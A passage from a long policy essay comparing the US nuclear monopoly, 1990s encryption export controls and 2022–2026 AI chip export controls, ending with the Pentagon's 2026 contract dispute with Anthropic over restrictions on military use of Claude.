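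Georgii Flerov, a physicist on the Soviet programme, later guessed that the spies had saved one or two years at most. In an interview described in Salon's *The Spy Who Changed Everything* (2017), he pointed out that the reactors, the plutonium and the conventional explosives all had to come from Soviet factories. Flerov had his colleagues' reputation to protect, so his figure may be low. But his reasoning is hard to fault, because stolen designs could not supply materials such as uranium. If he was right, the Soviet Union would have had its bomb in 1950 or 1951 without spies, and the American monopoly would have lasted only a year or two longer.

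Much of the help came from public information. In August 1945 the US Army published a general history of the project, including which methods of producing fissile material had worked. Steury also calls it an incalculable advantage to know for certain that a bomb was possible, which the United States had shown by bombing Hiroshima.

### Britain builds its own

Nobody in Washington meant to share the bomb unconditionally with the Soviet Union, an adversary, but Britain had helped to build the bomb. British scientists joined the Manhattan Project under a 1943 agreement, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration should continue after the war. Few people in Congress knew about either agreement, and the 1946 Act cut Britain off along with every other country. McMahon later told Churchill that he would have written a different law had he known about them.

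In January 1947 the prime minister, Clement Attlee, and a handful of ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, had already told colleagues that he wanted one with a Union Jack on it, so that no successor of his would be treated as his American counterpart had just treated him. Ministers were reacting to their exclusion from American research, but they also feared that the Americans might go home and leave Western Europe to the Red Army. Britain might well have wanted its own weapon even with full access to that research. The Act made the British programme separate and slower, and gave its supporters their best argument.

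Britain tested a bomb off Australia in October 1952. Congress had loosened the ban slightly a year earlier with *Public Law 235* (1951), which allowed some restricted data to go to other nations. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb. By then the Act had failed to keep the weapon from an ally, and the United States had more to gain from sharing its designs than from withholding them.

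### Why the monopoly brought so little

In *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), the political scientist George Quester asks why the United States did not use its four years to make sure that nobody else ever got the bomb. People asked the same question at the time. Groves wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before the danger grew. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a leader of the campaign for nuclear disarmament, argued that year for pressing the Soviet Union to accept international control and for treating refusal as a possible ground for war. The argument for acting early was that the American lead was temporary and a later war between two nuclear powers would be far worse.

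One answer is that the bombs could not have defeated the Soviet Union. In May 1949 an American military committee under General Hubert Harmon examined the plan for an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but not to force a surrender or stop the Red Army from overrunning Western Europe. Even in its last summer, the monopoly was not a decisive strategic advantage by Nick Bostrom's standard. A smaller strike on the Soviet atomic programme alone would have required knowing where its plants and mines were, and American intelligence had not located enough of them.

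Washington also did not expect a Soviet bomb until 1953, so it had little reason to start a war in 1948. Officials formally considered preventive war in the policy paper NSC 68 of April 1950, and rejected it as repugnant to Americans and unlikely to make the Soviet Union give in. Their objection appears to have been sincere, but the monopoly had already ended, which made preventive war easier to reject.

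Threats short of war had little demonstrable effect. Communists took power in Prague in February 1948, and in June Stalin closed the land routes to West Berlin. The United States moved B-29s, the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima, to Britain, but these particular aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. An airlift of food and coal kept the city going until Stalin lifted the blockade.

Some historians nonetheless think that the monopoly restrained Stalin. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, which draws on interviews and newly opened Soviet archives, Holloway concludes that the American bomb made Stalin more careful about using force, for fear of starting a war, but also less willing to compromise, for fear of looking weak. Marc Trachtenberg, a historian of the Cold War, puts more weight on the military balance. He sees a connection between the first Soviet nuclear test and Stalin's approval,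 a few months later in early 1950, of North Korea's attack on the South. The timing is consistent with that, but also with other explanations, because the Communists had just won in China and American troops had left South Korea. Holloway's view seems the safest. The monopoly may well have discouraged a Soviet attack, but it did not get Stalin to give anything up.

The end of the monopoly had clearer effects. Burr describes NSC 68, which called for massive military spending, as partly a response to the Soviet test, and says that Moscow had kept the test secret in the hope of avoiding such a response. The United States still had far more bombs. In 1950 it had 299 by the official count, while CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* estimates that the Soviet Union had five. Those five were enough to put Western European capitals at risk.

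State ownership worked at home, in that no American company or general used the bomb to become a rival centre of power, although firms such as General Electric ran the plants. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors under licence, but the government kept the weapons, and the President still decided whether to use them.

### Uranium and weights

People who argue about frontier AI often compare it to nuclear weapons, as the technology analyst Ben Thompson did during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Some proposals for an international AI project also resemble the 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy. The physical differences between AI and nuclear weapons limit how much such comparisons can prove.

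Fissile material is scarce, and making it takes a large industry. Its owner can notice when some is missing, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the originals in place. The difference is even greater in what espionage gives a rival. Even with Fuchs's information, the Soviet Union still had four years of building to do, but a government that stole a finished set of weights could run the model as soon as it had enough hardware. It would not have learned from the theft how to train the next model, which is the closest AI parallel to Flerov's point about factories.

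AI development is also harder to detect than a nuclear test. American aircraft found the Soviet test by collecting radioactive debris from the air. Training a model leaves no debris, and its developer does not have to demonstrate the result. Chips and data centres are easier to see, which makes compute the nearest equivalent of uranium. But better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of AI performance, and no comparable advance reduces the uranium needed for a bomb, so a limit on compute becomes less effective sooner.

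Nuclear bombs and AI models also differ in their uses. The Acheson–Lilienthal report found that civilian and military nuclear work were nearly identical up to the last stages, and a reactor can supply a city with electricity. But an assembled bomb can only explode, so a government could keep every bomb under guard without losing any civilian benefit. The same AI model weights can find a flaw in an enemy's network and summarise contracts for a hospital. Locking them away would deprive the developer of its income and its customers of a tool they use every day.

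The Atomic Energy Commission could own all the plutonium in the United States because nearly all of it came from reactors at one site in Washington state. A government would have more trouble owning every copy of a model's weights, because it would first have to find them.

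## Encryption export controls in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. For most of the 1990s the United States government tried to keep strong encryption from foreigners. Encryption programs were harder to control than plutonium, which the government had guarded by owning the plants that made it, because anyone can copy a program for free.

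Governments had good encryption almost to themselves until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for strangers to exchange secret messages without first meeting to agree on a key. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes officials discussing the "problem" of private encryption by the late 1970s. The US government therefore had no exclusive lead in the mathematics when the main dispute began in 1993, but it still had power over American software companies, which had a head start in the world market.

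### Munitions and key lengths

Until 1996 the State Department listed encryption as a munition, because its main users had been soldiers and spies. The cryptographer Matt Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, notes that the same laws covered rocket launchers. Americans could make and sell encryption freely at home, but they needed a licence to export a product or program that contained it. The government restricted exports so that the National Security Agency (NSA) could keep reading the foreign communications it intercepted. A State Department official, quoted in the Ninth Circuit appeals court's ruling in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), said the spread of encryption would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to deny the government information it needed.

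Officials set the export limit by key length. Each added bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A computer testing a million keys a second would take under two weeks to test every 40-bit key, but about 2,300 years to test every 56-bit key. An agency with thousands of faster machines could finish far sooner. Kehl and colleagues describe a series of limits and offers, as does Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*.

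| Key length | Possible keys | What the government allowed or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | The usual export limit until late 1996 |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | Exports for two years from late 1996, if the maker promised to develop products with a way to recover keys |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | A mid-1990s proposal in which certified private firms would hold copies of the keys |
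| 80 bits | 1.2 septillion | The Clipper chip, with the government able to recover the keys |

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls with a 56-bit key. Officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and they persuaded the company to switch to an NSA design, the Clipper chip, which the government announced in April 1993. At the start of each call, the chip sent a copy of the call's key, encrypted with a second key. Two agencies would each hold part of the second key, and police with a court order could collect both parts and listen. Anyone else would have to break an 80-bit key. Companies could export products containing the chip, which gave them a reason to cooperate.

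Few people wanted the Clipper chip, and 80 per cent of Americans opposed it in a March 1994 poll. Criminals could use other encryption, and a store of every user's keys would attract thieves. The NSA kept the chip's encryption algorithm secret, so outside experts could not check it. AT&T's device cost over $1,000 just as software was becoming able to do the same job for almost nothing. Foreign buyers had even less reason to pay for equipment that let American agents listen to their calls. Matt Blaze, who then worked for AT&T, found in 1994 that a user could keep the chip's strong encryption while blocking the government's access, but he thinks the plan would have failed anyway because of the cost and the key store. AT&T was the only company that produced a full Clipper product.

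The administration then proposed software versions in which private firms would hold the keys, and used export licences to promote them. More than fifty companies joined an alliance to develop such systems. Their licences for 56-bit products ran for six months at a time, and a company that made too little progress could lose its licence. The scheme needed other governments to adopt it. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse it, and the European Commission rejected it.

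### PGP and Bernstein

Philip Zimmermann's free program Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, gave strong encryption to anyone with a home computer. He said he would share it only with other Americans. It was posted only on US sites, but foreigners could reach them, and PGP soon spread around the world. The Customs Service began a formal investigation in 1993. Three years later the US Attorney's office in California announced, without giving a reason, that it would not prosecute anyone over PGP.

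By 1994 the rules were producing odd results. That year an engineer, Phil Karn, asked to export a cryptography textbook and a disk containing the code printed in the book. The State Department allowed the book to be exported but classed the disk as a munition. According to Jarvis and Martin, more than 1,500 copies of the book had already sold overseas.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued the government in 1995 after the State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish an encryption method. The method's source code, the text that programmers write, filled fewer than four printed pages. Bernstein argued that the licence requirement violated the First Amendment. The trial judge agreed, and an appeals panel upheld the ruling by two votes to one in May 1999.

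The majority reasoned that programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas, much as economists use graphs, so it is speech even though it can also run a computer. The licence requirement therefore restrained speech before publication, and it lacked the necessary safeguards. Officials could refuse a licence on any ground of national security or foreign policy. A case referred to the President had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision. The Ninth Circuit called its holding narrow. It did not find that all software is expressive, and it left open the status of object code, the version that a computer executes. The dissenting judge objected that nearly everyone who wants encryption code wants to use it rather than discuss it.

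The ruling lasted less than five months before the court granted the government's request for a rehearing by a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the government loosened its rules before the rehearing, the appeals court sent the case back in April 2000, and in 2003 the trial judge held that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue. The case left no binding appeals ruling that code is speech, though people often cite it as proof of that. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the encryption disputes, that they established that a government can control code, but Bernstein's suit did not settle that either.

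### From the State Department to Commerce

*Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), issued on 15 November 1996, set the terms for moving commercial encryption from the munitions list to Commerce Department control. A White House (1996) memorandum of the same day cited both the growing use of encryption to protect private data and the value of the market to the American economy.

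The order was stricter than the change of department suggests. Export law had rules for products that foreign competitors already sold, but Clinton ordered that they not apply to encryption. He added that courts could not review facts about foreign products without exposing secrets. He also declared that the government controlled encryption software because of what it did, not because of any information it contained. This declaration looks like a reply to Bernstein, who had won his first ruling seven months earlier.

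The Commerce Department took over at the end of December and for a time used export licences to promote key recovery. The administration eventually gave up those conditions too. In September 1999 it announced that it would end virtually all restrictions on exporting retail encryption products, whatever their key length, and by spring 2000 new rules had also eased the controls on open-source encryption. The software companies won by lobbying, without defying the state, and the Commerce Department kept its general power to license exports.

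### Why the controls failed

The officials in charge were not very worried about PGP, the usual example of why governments cannot control software. Jarvis and Martin interviewed about a dozen people from both sides of the dispute. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's encryption committee, called PGP "background noise". Several others remembered it as far too hard for ordinary people to use. Stewart Baker, once the NSA's general counsel, said the agency would gladly have let amateurs write whatever encryption software they liked if no company earning more than $10 million a year had tried to write any. It expected small developers to make mistakes that it could exploit. Because software could be copied freely, the government could not keep encryption from determined users. But there were few of them, and copying alone did not put encryption into the software that everyone else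 used.

Foreign suppliers did more damage to the policy. In June 1993 an American software trade association counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. At least 48 of the foreign products used the same 56-bit method as AT&T's original telephone device, when American companies could normally export only 40-bit encryption. The association was lobbying against the controls, but a government advisory panel reached a similar view in 1998. It found that firms in Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Russia and Israel had gained from American policy, and that some American companies were arranging for foreign partners to add the encryption to their programs. Customers and competitors shut out of American encryption found or built their own, as Britain had with its bomb, but at much lower cost because the mathematics was already published.

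American companies could then tell the government that the controls were costing them sales without keeping encryption from anyone. Microsoft and the encryption firm RSA led the lobbying. Jarvis and Martin conclude that this pressure was decisive. Baker agreed in part, saying that privacy groups would probably have lost without Silicon Valley. The interviews took place more than twenty years after the events, and many of the people had reputations to defend. The study also explains the end of key escrow, the plan to hold copies of encryption keys, rather than the end of export controls, although the government had tied the two together. Its conclusion is still convincing, but the companies' argument depended on the existence of foreign competitors, so the effects of lobbying and foreign competition are hard to weigh separately.

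The evidence for constitutional limits is mixed. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, thought the court rulings were the main driver. McConnell said the cases never came up in the policy papers sent to the President. Judges also disagreed. Karn lost in Washington in 1996, and an Ohio judge rejected a similar claim by a law professor in 1998. The government changed its rules twice while Bernstein's suit was under way, and so never had to defend them before the larger panel. The timing suggests the suit had some influence, but the companies were pressing for the same changes.

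### Seven years of weaker products

Officials could reply that the controls had worked for a while, since one of their purposes was to delay strong encryption abroad. Kehl and colleagues report that Apple, Microsoft and Lotus had to make separate foreign versions of their products, with weak encryption or none. Many smaller companies could not afford two versions and sold the weak one to Americans too. Blaze says that the threat of prosecution was enough to keep strong encryption out of products and standards while engineers were building the foundations of the web. Strong encryption became a common built-in feature only after the rules changed.

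On that evidence, the controls may have delayed strong encryption in mass-market products by six or seven years, counting from 1993, when foreign encryption products were on sale. The delay was probably shorter, because few people shopped or banked online in 1993 and demand would have taken time to grow. It also left Americans more vulnerable to theft and spying.

It is harder to say whether the government gained much in return. In 2010, a decade after the rules changed, American police encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never stopped them getting the evidence. But the controls were mainly meant to help the NSA's work abroad, for which there are no public figures.

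### From PGP to model weights

Leaked model weights would be as easy to copy as PGP, and no government could recall them. But PGP ran on any home computer, whereas a frontier model needs costly hardware to run and a large cluster to train. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier systems is in two countries. A leak would therefore first help governments, companies and well-funded criminals, though more people could use the weights as hardware became cheaper.

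Easy copying is therefore a problem mainly for open-weight models. It affects a closed model only if someone steals the weights. A competitor can train its own model on many of a closed model's answers, a practice called distillation, but this copies only part of the original's ability and requires more compute.

Foreign supply weakens controls on closed models too, though less than it weakened controls on encryption. A small Swiss firm could write good encryption from published mathematics, but it could not train a frontier model. In 2026 the main foreign alternatives to American models come from China. Even one foreign supplier can undercut a control if it publishes its models' weights.

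Commercial pressure like that of the 1990s applies most strongly to closed models, because their developers depend on selling access. Developers that give their weights away have fewer sales to lose. Woodward and Rogoyski find that most closed-model developers carry a level of debt relative to income that few other industries would tolerate. Foreign buyers, who in the 1990s avoided products that American agents could read, now have a reason to avoid services that Washington can shut off, as it did in June 2026.

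The constitutional argument applies mainly to open-weight models, and it is weaker for them than it was for Bernstein. People read source code to learn how a method works, but nobody can read trillions of weights that way, so weights are closer to object code, which the judges did not rule on. Developers of closed models do not want to publish their weights, so they could hardly object to a ban on publishing them and would have to argue instead that their models' answers are speech.

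The controls of the 1990s worked best on large companies that had a lot to lose. Closed frontier models come from even fewer companies, all of them known to the government, so controls on those models should be easier to enforce than controls on encryption were. Their effect depends on what else an adversary can get. Hoefer contrasts two approaches: controlling a model only if it adds to what an adversary already has access to, and controlling any dangerous capability regardless. Clinton's order took the second approach to encryption, and his administration abandoned most of the controls within three years. Hoefer's best argument for that approach is that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. The argument is stronger for unpublished weights than it was for encryption, whose mathematics had been public since 1976. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a government can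 restrict only the hardware that runs them, as the United States began to do with chips for China in 2022.

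## Chip export controls and the ownership of compute

On 7 October 2022 the United States barred the sale to China of the chips most useful for AI, along with much of the machinery and software for making them. Unlike strong encryption, which had crossed borders as a file, chips have to be physically shipped from a factory, so a government has several chances to stop them.

### Why hardware is easier to control than software

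Compute governance is the use of this hardware to influence who builds AI, and how. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), published sixteen months after the first American rule, makes the case for it at length. Large clusters are hard to hide, since even 20,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Whoever has the chips can stop others from using them, if necessary by disconnecting them. An inspector can also measure computing power, unlike a research team's talent, by counting chips and looking up how many operations each performs per second.

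The paper acknowledges most of the gaps in its argument. An owner could put a data centre underground, though nobody had yet demonstrated this with a large AI cluster. Locating a data centre does not reveal whether its chips are being used to train a model or recommend videos. A trained model may need only a few dozen chips to run, so hardware controls are much better at limiting who can train a frontier model than who can use a stolen or published one.

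Few companies make the hardware. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon and took decades and billions of dollars to develop. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to manufacture the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. NVIDIA designs most of those chips, and in early 2024 it had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. Four or five customers have provided about half of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue since 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware.

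American law applies directly to NVIDIA and its largest customers. ASML and TSMC are foreign, but under the foreign direct product rule the United States also claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical essay from 2025, says that the 2022 controls drew in the Netherlands and Japan against their will and that both still resist parts of them.

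### The American rules, 2022 to 2026

The first rule covered data-centre chips above a set performance level but not consumer products such as gaming chips. NVIDIA designed slower chips for China that stayed below the limit. In October 2023 the Commerce Department changed the thresholds. NVIDIA made another chip to comply, the H20, but the US government blocked it in April 2025.

Chinese companies could still get chips through other countries or rent them there. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration responded with the AI Diffusion Framework, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and eighteen close allies could buy chips with few restrictions, China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained barred, and all other countries faced limits on quantity. The framework also controlled the weights of closed models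 trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold already used in an American reporting rule of 2023. No publicly known model had needed that much computation when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

The Trump administration dropped the framework in May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, but did not formally repeal it for another eighteen months. In the meantime, companies were unsure which parts still applied, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the repealing rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

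The administration then allowed China a better chip than the H20. In December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy NVIDIA's H200, which is faster than the H100 and belongs to the same Hopper generation. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months, arguing that a ban on sales would benefit Chinese chipmakers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that took effect in January. China could receive at most half as many chips as NVIDIA shipped to American customers. An independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and a 25 per cent tariff applied to eligible chips that passed through the United States on their way to China.

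By July Washington had licensed more buyers, but Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that H200 deliveries were still negligible. Beijing was now withholding approval for large imports because it wanted its companies to buy Chinese processors. According to Reuters reporting carried in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, while several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

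NVIDIA nevertheless reported $2.4 billion of Hopper sales to China for the quarter ending on 25 October. Chip companies usually record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, so some of those chips may still be in Hong Kong. On 17 November NVIDIA, which had won a change in the rules earlier in the year, said that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, and gave no reason. The same day it announced a board committee on national security and export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Huang had left the company the week before.

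A new American rule, released the day before, dealt with renting chips, which earlier controls had mostly left alone because the chips themselves never went to China. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide significant computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Clusters that train frontier models are far larger, so a Chinese developer could hardly rent enough computing power to train one without a supplier needing a licence.

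The rule can also cover chips that a foreign data centre installed years ago, if the owner later rents them to Chinese customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns suppliers that the government will presume they knew of a forbidden use if a data centre refuses to identify its customers. Shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need licences as well, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States. The rule exempts systems that recommend products and posts to users.

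It also removed the Diffusion Framework's control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. Formal American policy on weights is therefore looser than it was in January 2025, although the Commerce Department showed in June that it would restrict access to a running model by letter.

### Who owns the chips

Governments once owned many of the largest computers. The United States, China and Russia have long run supercomputing programmes, and Japan spent nearly $1 billion on its Fugaku machine, mostly for scientific work. Companies own most AI clusters, and public spending is now small compared with theirs. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Several governments are building public AI clusters, partly because university researchers can no longer afford the experiments that companies run.

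The best public figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which converts different chips into the equivalent number of H100s. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of them, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, mostly chips of its own design. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, a smaller share than before.

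Woodward and Rogoyski's figure of about 90 per cent for the United States and China can mislead, because nearly all of that is American. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, largely because American companies were spending so much, so China's share could have fallen even while its own purchases grew. A falling Chinese share therefore does not by itself show that the controls worked.

The owners and users of compute are often different companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much compute the main developers could use, but describes these numbers as more tentative. The rows below overlap because, for example, some of Google's chips run Anthropic's models.

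| Company | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | How it gets them |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million | Owns them and rents many to others |
| Meta | About 2.3 million | Owns them and has begun to rent more |
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Rents, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| All Chinese companies | Just over 1 million | Own them; smuggled and rented chips not counted |
| Anthropic | Probably over 1 million | Rents, mainly from Amazon and Google |
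| SpaceXAI (then xAI) | 600,000 to 700,000 | Owns most of them |

The five American developers, including Google's and Meta's own laboratories, probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest ran advertising systems, smaller models and much else. But OpenAI and Anthropic are growing faster than the industry. In a simple illustration by Epoch AI, the two start with a fifth of the world's compute, grow a third faster than the total, and have about four fifths within five years. Chip production would probably limit them before they reached that share, but the trend is towards fewer users of frontier-scale compute.

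### Renting from a competitor

Anthropic's main suppliers of computing power also develop models. Google sells Gemini, which competes with Claude, and Amazon has its own AI division. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre owned by its competitor SpaceXAI, and part of a second one. It will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025.

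A supplier in this position can gain an advantage without cutting anyone off. It can keep the newest chips for its own laboratory, or give a competitor less capacity than it asks for when chips are scarce. Chips were scarce in 2026, when the hourly price of renting one rose by about 30 per cent. A supplier can also estimate how fast its competitor is growing from the size of its orders.

But suppliers need the income from renting out compute. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and a cloud company that treated one developer badly would worry the others. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have added suppliers, so no single one could stop all their work. Switching suppliers at short notice would still be hard. One Amazon campus in Indiana held about 500,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic at the end of 2025, possibly close to half of Anthropic's total compute,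 and few owners have that much spare capacity.

When a developer rents compute, a government can also reach it through the owner of the machines. This makes OpenAI and Anthropic weaker candidates for rival centres of power than Google or SpaceX, which train frontier models and also own the chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered investing in their own compute, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026.

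### How China responded

Chinese buyers smuggled chips from the start. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. The range is wide because successful smugglers leave few records, but trade statistics provide some evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this gap as consistent with large-scale smuggling.

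These numbers can support either side. Smugglers got about as much compute past the controls as xAI had at the time, enough to supply a serious developer. But this was only about 3 per cent of the world's stock, and smuggling on that scale could not bring China close to the American companies.

Chinese companies also made more of their own chips. In 2024 Huawei reportedly produced 200,000 of its Ascend 910B processors, while NVIDIA legally delivered about a million chips to China. Within two years, according to Tom's Hardware, NVIDIA's share of the Chinese market had fallen below 60 per cent and Chinese makers had delivered 1.65 million AI chips. The site still puts Chinese data-centre chips five to ten years behind American ones. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the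 largest in the world.

China might have built this industry anyway. Sastry and colleagues cite analysts who point out that Beijing was working towards independence in chips long before October 2022, and others who fear that the controls sped up that effort. Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests that it will now give up some compute to pursue independence. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would have increased the compute that Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025 by more than half. By late 2026, China's government was keeping a large amount of compute from the country's developers, in addition to what Washington withheld.

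China also controls supplies that other countries depend on. It restricted exports of raw materials for chipmaking in 2023, and by May 2025 its retaliation covered critical minerals and rare earths, which carmakers and electronics firms need. After the November 2026 rule, its commerce ministry promised countermeasures but did not name any.

Chinese developers also learned to do more with fewer chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint, because better algorithms can replace some of them. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose open-weight model competed with American models at a far lower price. Chatham House acknowledges that the controls limited Chinese companies' computing resources. It does not consider that American developers can use the same methods on many more chips, particularly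 when DeepSeek publishes its models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited compute. Anthropic favours strict controls, so it has an interest in that view, but a shortage of chips does limit a developer's ability to turn good ideas into frontier models.

The measured gap between the two countries' models is harder to interpret. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 test by the British and American governments in which Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The difference is substantial, but it covers only one field and does not show how much of the gap comes from chips and how much from data, staff or what each developer chose to train for.

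Chatham House recommends checking who uses frontier systems through the cloud as well as who buys chips, and the November rule was a step in that direction. Chatham House also warns that Washington's frequent policy changes give allies a reason to depend less on American technology. In four years the government banned a series of chips, wrote a worldwide system of controls that it never enforced, and approved sales that mostly did not happen. A buyer in Malaysia or Brazil who planned a data centre around any one of these policies would have had to change the plan.

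### The risk to Taiwan

Ben Thompson objects that the controls would weaken one of the things that protect Taiwan from a Chinese attack. American AI depends on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, an island that Beijing claims. As long as Chinese companies also depend on those factories, China would damage itself by destroying them. If the United States cuts China off from the factories' best products, China has less to lose from an attack that would cripple American AI.

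The Cairo Review describes a related danger. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to a decisive strategic advantage using chips from Taiwan, fear of losing the race might lead it to act against the island when it otherwise would not. Both arguments imply that a larger American lead makes Taiwan less safe.

China was never completely cut off. The H200 comes from TSMC's factories, as do smuggled and rented NVIDIA chips. The objection also assumes that China would stay dependent if Washington let it buy. In 2026 Washington let it buy an advanced chip, though not the newest, and Beijing turned away most of the supply. Looser rules might therefore have preserved less dependence than Thompson's argument requires, and they would have given Chinese developers more compute while that dependence lasted.

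American policy could also reduce the damage an attack would do. The United States has committed about $50 billion in subsidies to chip manufacturing, and domestic factories would leave it less exposed regardless of what it sold to China. But advanced factories take years to build, and the imbalance Thompson describes will remain until they can replace Taiwan's output. The November 2026 rule makes that imbalance somewhat worse, because renting capacity abroad was one of the main ways Chinese companies still relied on Taiwanese chips.

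The objection is sound, because a country with less to lose from a war has one less reason to avoid it. But its importance depends on how much chips matter to Beijing compared with the risk of fighting the United States, the loss of foreign trade and its claim to Taiwan, which predates AI chips by decades.

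## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Chip controls determine who may build frontier models. In early 2026 the US government and Anthropic, an American developer, argued over what the US military may do with a model it has already bought.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the Pentagon had regarded these terms as a security risk before the dispute. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while the terms were in force, after 18 months of vetting.

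The two exclusions were only a contractual promise. Once the Pentagon or its main contractor had a copy of the model, Anthropic could not see what users asked it, alter it or shut it down.

### From negotiation to ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary (the administration calls him secretary of war), ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

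In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive gave a different reason for each exception (Amodei, 2026). He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because he considered current models too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human. He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them reliable. Better models could therefore remove much of his objection to autonomous weapons, but they would strengthen his objection to surveillance.

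A military operation made the talks harder. Officials had Claude on their screens while American forces seized Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. According to a Semafor report quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, an Anthropic official later discussed the raid with an executive at Palantir, a contractor that supplied Claude to the military. Believing that the official disapproved, the executive told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied having objected, and Amodei told the Pentagon this before it acted against the company.

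Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

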